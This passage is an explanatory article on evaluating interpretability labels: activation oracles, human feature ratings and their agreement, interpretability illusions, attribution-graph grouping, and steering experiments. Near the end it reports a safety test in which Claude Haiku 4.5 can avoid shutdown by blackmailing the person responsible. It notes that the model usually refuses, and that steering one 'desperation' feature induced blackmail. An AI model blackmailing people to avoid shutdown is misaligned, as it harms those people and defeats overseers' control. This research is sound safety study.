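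SAEExplainer inserts vectors in the same way as *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that these matched or beat existing methods on tests of auditing models. An oracle can answer questions, such as which topic the model is representing, without a feature dictionary. It is less suited to labelling features. In all six layers that He and colleagues tested, its labels predicted activating texts less well than Neuronpedia's default labels. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also cites a later method that reduces made-up answers by keeping only those on which repeated samples agree. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*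 (2026), an oracle may also fail to report a concept that the activation contains. Even a perfect oracle of this kind wouldn't provide a circuit. The version in that study reads activations from layer 18 only, so if a model could reach the same activations there either by recalling a fact or by working it out, the oracle couldn't distinguish the two.

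## Human judgement and intervention tests

Wrong labels can get high automated scores, so researchers often add a human check or an experiment. To rate a feature, a person reads texts that activate it and decides whether they share a clear theme. To judge a circuit, a person decides whether the links between features form a sensible explanation. In an intervention, researchers change a feature inside the model and compare the result with a prediction.

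| Check | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a feature | The texts shown have something in common | Whether other texts fit, and whether the model uses the feature |
| Judging a circuit | The explanation is coherent and fits the graph | Whether the model works that way |
| Changing a feature | The feature can affect the output as predicted | What normally activates it, and by which route it acts |

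### Rating features

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used blind ratings to test whether a new SAE design made features harder to understand. Its encoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five raters judged whether 150 features from Pythia-2.8B were understandable, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new features averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), which makes them comparable to the old ones but not clearly better.

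*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared three SAE designs on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters judged 405 features from 81 SAEs and found the designs about equally interpretable. Automated scores from Gemini Flash showed small average differences between the designs.

In both studies, each feature had only one rater, so the results can't show whether two people would agree. They also don't show whether the features are useful for tracing. The researchers acknowledge that the first study didn't test whether features are causally meaningful steps in the model's computation. In the second, they say it is unclear how well such ratings predict usefulness for tasks like circuit analysis.

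Raters can also err in both directions. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together inspected 30 features per SAE. They thought they had probably accepted some features that had several meanings and missed some abstract ones.

### Do raters agree?

People and language models often make the same predictions from a label. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators did the language model's job in automated scoring for 30 features from Gemma-2-2B. Each made 450 predictions about when the features would be active. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74.

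A match rate can be high because most passages are easy. Suppose 13 of 15 passages obviously have nothing to do with a label. Two judges who agree on those and guess on the other two will match on about 14 of 15, or 93%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The researchers behind *From Input to Output* used it to check their agent's descriptions of how a feature's activating texts relate to its effects. Two SAE researchers independently rated the plausibility of 40 descriptions, without seeing the automated scores. They agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, where chance would give about 57%, so kappa was 0.83. The automated score matched one rater's decisions 95% of the time and the other's 92.5%.

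The same two raters agreed less often on whether a feature's input and output meanings were equivalent, related or unconnected. They chose the same category for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58. This lower agreement makes less precise the paper's finding, one of its main ones, that 70.7% of the 215 features with good input and output descriptions had an output meaning that was not equivalent to the input meaning. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

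Agreement between evaluators can also be no better than chance. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports how nine evaluators rated explanations of two other kinds of neural network, a variational autoencoder and a convolutional network. For the autoencoder, their scores were identical 32% of the time and within one point 78% of the time, but kappa was slightly below zero. People choosing at random among three neighbouring scores would get almost the same percentages (33% and 78%). The paper attributes the disagreement to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently. Ratings of language-model features may well be more reliable, but a high share of scores within one point of each other is weak evidence of that.

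### When convincing examples mislead

Raters can agree and still be wrong about a feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences described dated historical events, and in novels they were about characters taking out an object, such as a document or a business card. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have had a clear but misleading explanation of the neuron.

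Two annotators looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences, and they disagreed about 8% of the neurons. But they found patterns for 82% of random directions in the model's activation space. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the patterns come partly from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble each other, whether or not the direction has a meaning in the model.

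SAE features can mislead people in a similar way. Anthropic named one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge, based on the texts that activated it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's automated ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. The name may fit the strong activations but not most of the others. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, crowdsourced ratings typically have the same problem because raters see only the inputs with the highest activations. Its method of choosing more informative inputs reduced the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

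Stored examples can miss part of a feature's meaning. For one feature in Gemma-2-2B, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly highlighted the English word "the". The agent in *From Input to Output* tried every token in the vocabulary and found that the feature was also active on Italian words for "in the", such as "nel" and "nella".

### Circuits need judgement too

Circuit analysis still requires human judgement. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features into *supernodes*. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", three features respond to "digital" with different capitalization and in different contexts. The researchers treat the three as one because this prompt depends only on the word starting with D.

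The right way to group features depends on the prompt and on what the researcher wants to explain. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping using decoder directions or the links in the graph, but no method handled all the cases they needed. They didn't score their groupings and left readers to judge them.

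Groups are necessary partly because of *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary learns several narrow features instead of a general one. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features in larger CLTs were less general. "Say 'during'" may be a useful description of a group, but no single feature in the dictionary fits it. Different members of the group are active on different prompts, so it is also hard to tell whether a circuit found on one prompt applies to another.

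Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are successes, so those examples don't show how often a graph leads to a good explanation.

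Still, a graph can show that a researcher's expectations were wrong. When Haiku wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line. But the graph had "rabbit" features at the line break, before the second line began. When they replaced the "rabbit" features with "green" features there, the probability of the final word changed, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

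### Automating the grouping

In a method first posted in November 2025, Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to several related prompts. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes four or five variations. One feature seems to respond to "is" in the original prompt, but across the variations it is active on different words just before "capital", so it more likely helps the model output "capital". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a group.

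For Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of the 1,182 features considered into eight groups. A hand-labelled graph had 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups had a higher replacement score than the manual ones (0.53 against 0.30), which isn't surprising, since they include over 20 times as many features.

A better way to compare the groups is to test whether they can control the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo suppressed features for another state and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states, the manual groups for 38, and random features for none. This compares only the strengthened features. The suppressed features always came from the automatic method, because the other 49 graphs had no manual labels.

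The method worked less well on some other topics. The table gives the percentage of attempted swaps that produced the intended answer. The last column gives the results for features chosen for their large influence in the graph, without regard to meaning.

| Topic | Automatic groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
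| Founders of companies | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

These are best-case numbers, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and many steering strengths for each swap. They ran the same kind of search with random features, so the search doesn't explain the gap. The method uses the graph to select features but groups them by when they are active. Grouping features by their activations on a few well-chosen prompts worked about as well here as human grouping.

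### Steering as a test of a label

To test a label by steering, researchers need a specific prediction. If switching off "Texas" features stops the model from saying "Austin", the intervention may just have disrupted the model. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four topics, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled ones did. A particular new answer is much less likely to appear by accident, so predicting one correctly is better evidence for the label.

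Even a specific result can be misleading if it is explained only after the fact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The model may have added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should produce 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, and the researchers advise against reading much into such patterns.

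Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They also treated changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence, because their method guarantees some of the effects on other features.

Researchers also disagree about whether successful interventions can create illusions of their own. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that they can when the interventions target learned directions in a model's activations. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

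### Do downstream connections add anything?

In a preliminary experiment published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner directly tested whether information about a circuit improves on a label. They started with two CLT features that both seemed to be about green. The features activated on similar texts, promoted similar words and were active on the same token when the model had to name the colour of grass. But inhibiting one of them changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

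The researchers then used TWERA to find the later features that each one affects most. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, so the researchers asked for the hex value of green while inhibiting that feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The label "green" was correct but incomplete, because it left out the feature's role in writing hex codes. The first experiment also shows why a failed steering test on one prompt isn't enough to reject a label.

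To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. If the correct feature came in place $r$ out of $n$, the score was

$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

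| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted words did, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average place of 2.8, and 0.355 corresponds to 2.4. Guessing gives 3. With only ten groups, these averages could easily change. The researchers also chose features that looked alike, so activating texts should do better on features in general.

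The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing the person responsible. The model usually recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

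These results concern a feature's effects, so they don't show whether knowing its causes also helps. Researchers can also learn about these effects in other ways. When a language model used the descriptions from *From Input to Output* to choose features for steering on 500 test cases, a combined measure of steering success was 23% higher than with no selection.

### Same labels, different mechanisms

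Even with correct labels and a successful steering test, we may not know how a model reached its answer. For example, two simplified models complete the prompt about the state containing Dallas using the same three features, "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". In the two-step model, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin". In the direct model, "Dallas" activates both other features, and "Texas" has no effect on the answer. Every link has a strength of 1, so all three features have an activation of 1 on the prompt in both models.

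The features are active on the same texts in both models, so they would get the same labels. Steering "Dallas" doesn't separate the models either, but intervening on "Texas" does:

| Intervention | "Say Austin", two-step model | "Say Austin", direct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set "Dallas" to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set "Dallas" to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set "Texas" to 0, leave "Dallas" at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set "Dallas" to 0, hold "Texas" at 1 | 1 | 0 |

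An attribution graph would suggest which of these interventions to try, but it couldn't settle the question by itself, since CLTs can skip steps.

Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment on Haiku. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state as an intermediate step.

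This doesn't rule out a direct link, and the researchers conclude that Haiku uses both routes. Suppose "say Austin" gets 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.4 directly from "Dallas". Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives "say Sacramento" 0.6 and leaves "say Austin" at 0.4, so the model still answers "Sacramento". One could measure the direct route by suppressing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal value, which in this example would lower "say Austin" from 1 to 0.6.
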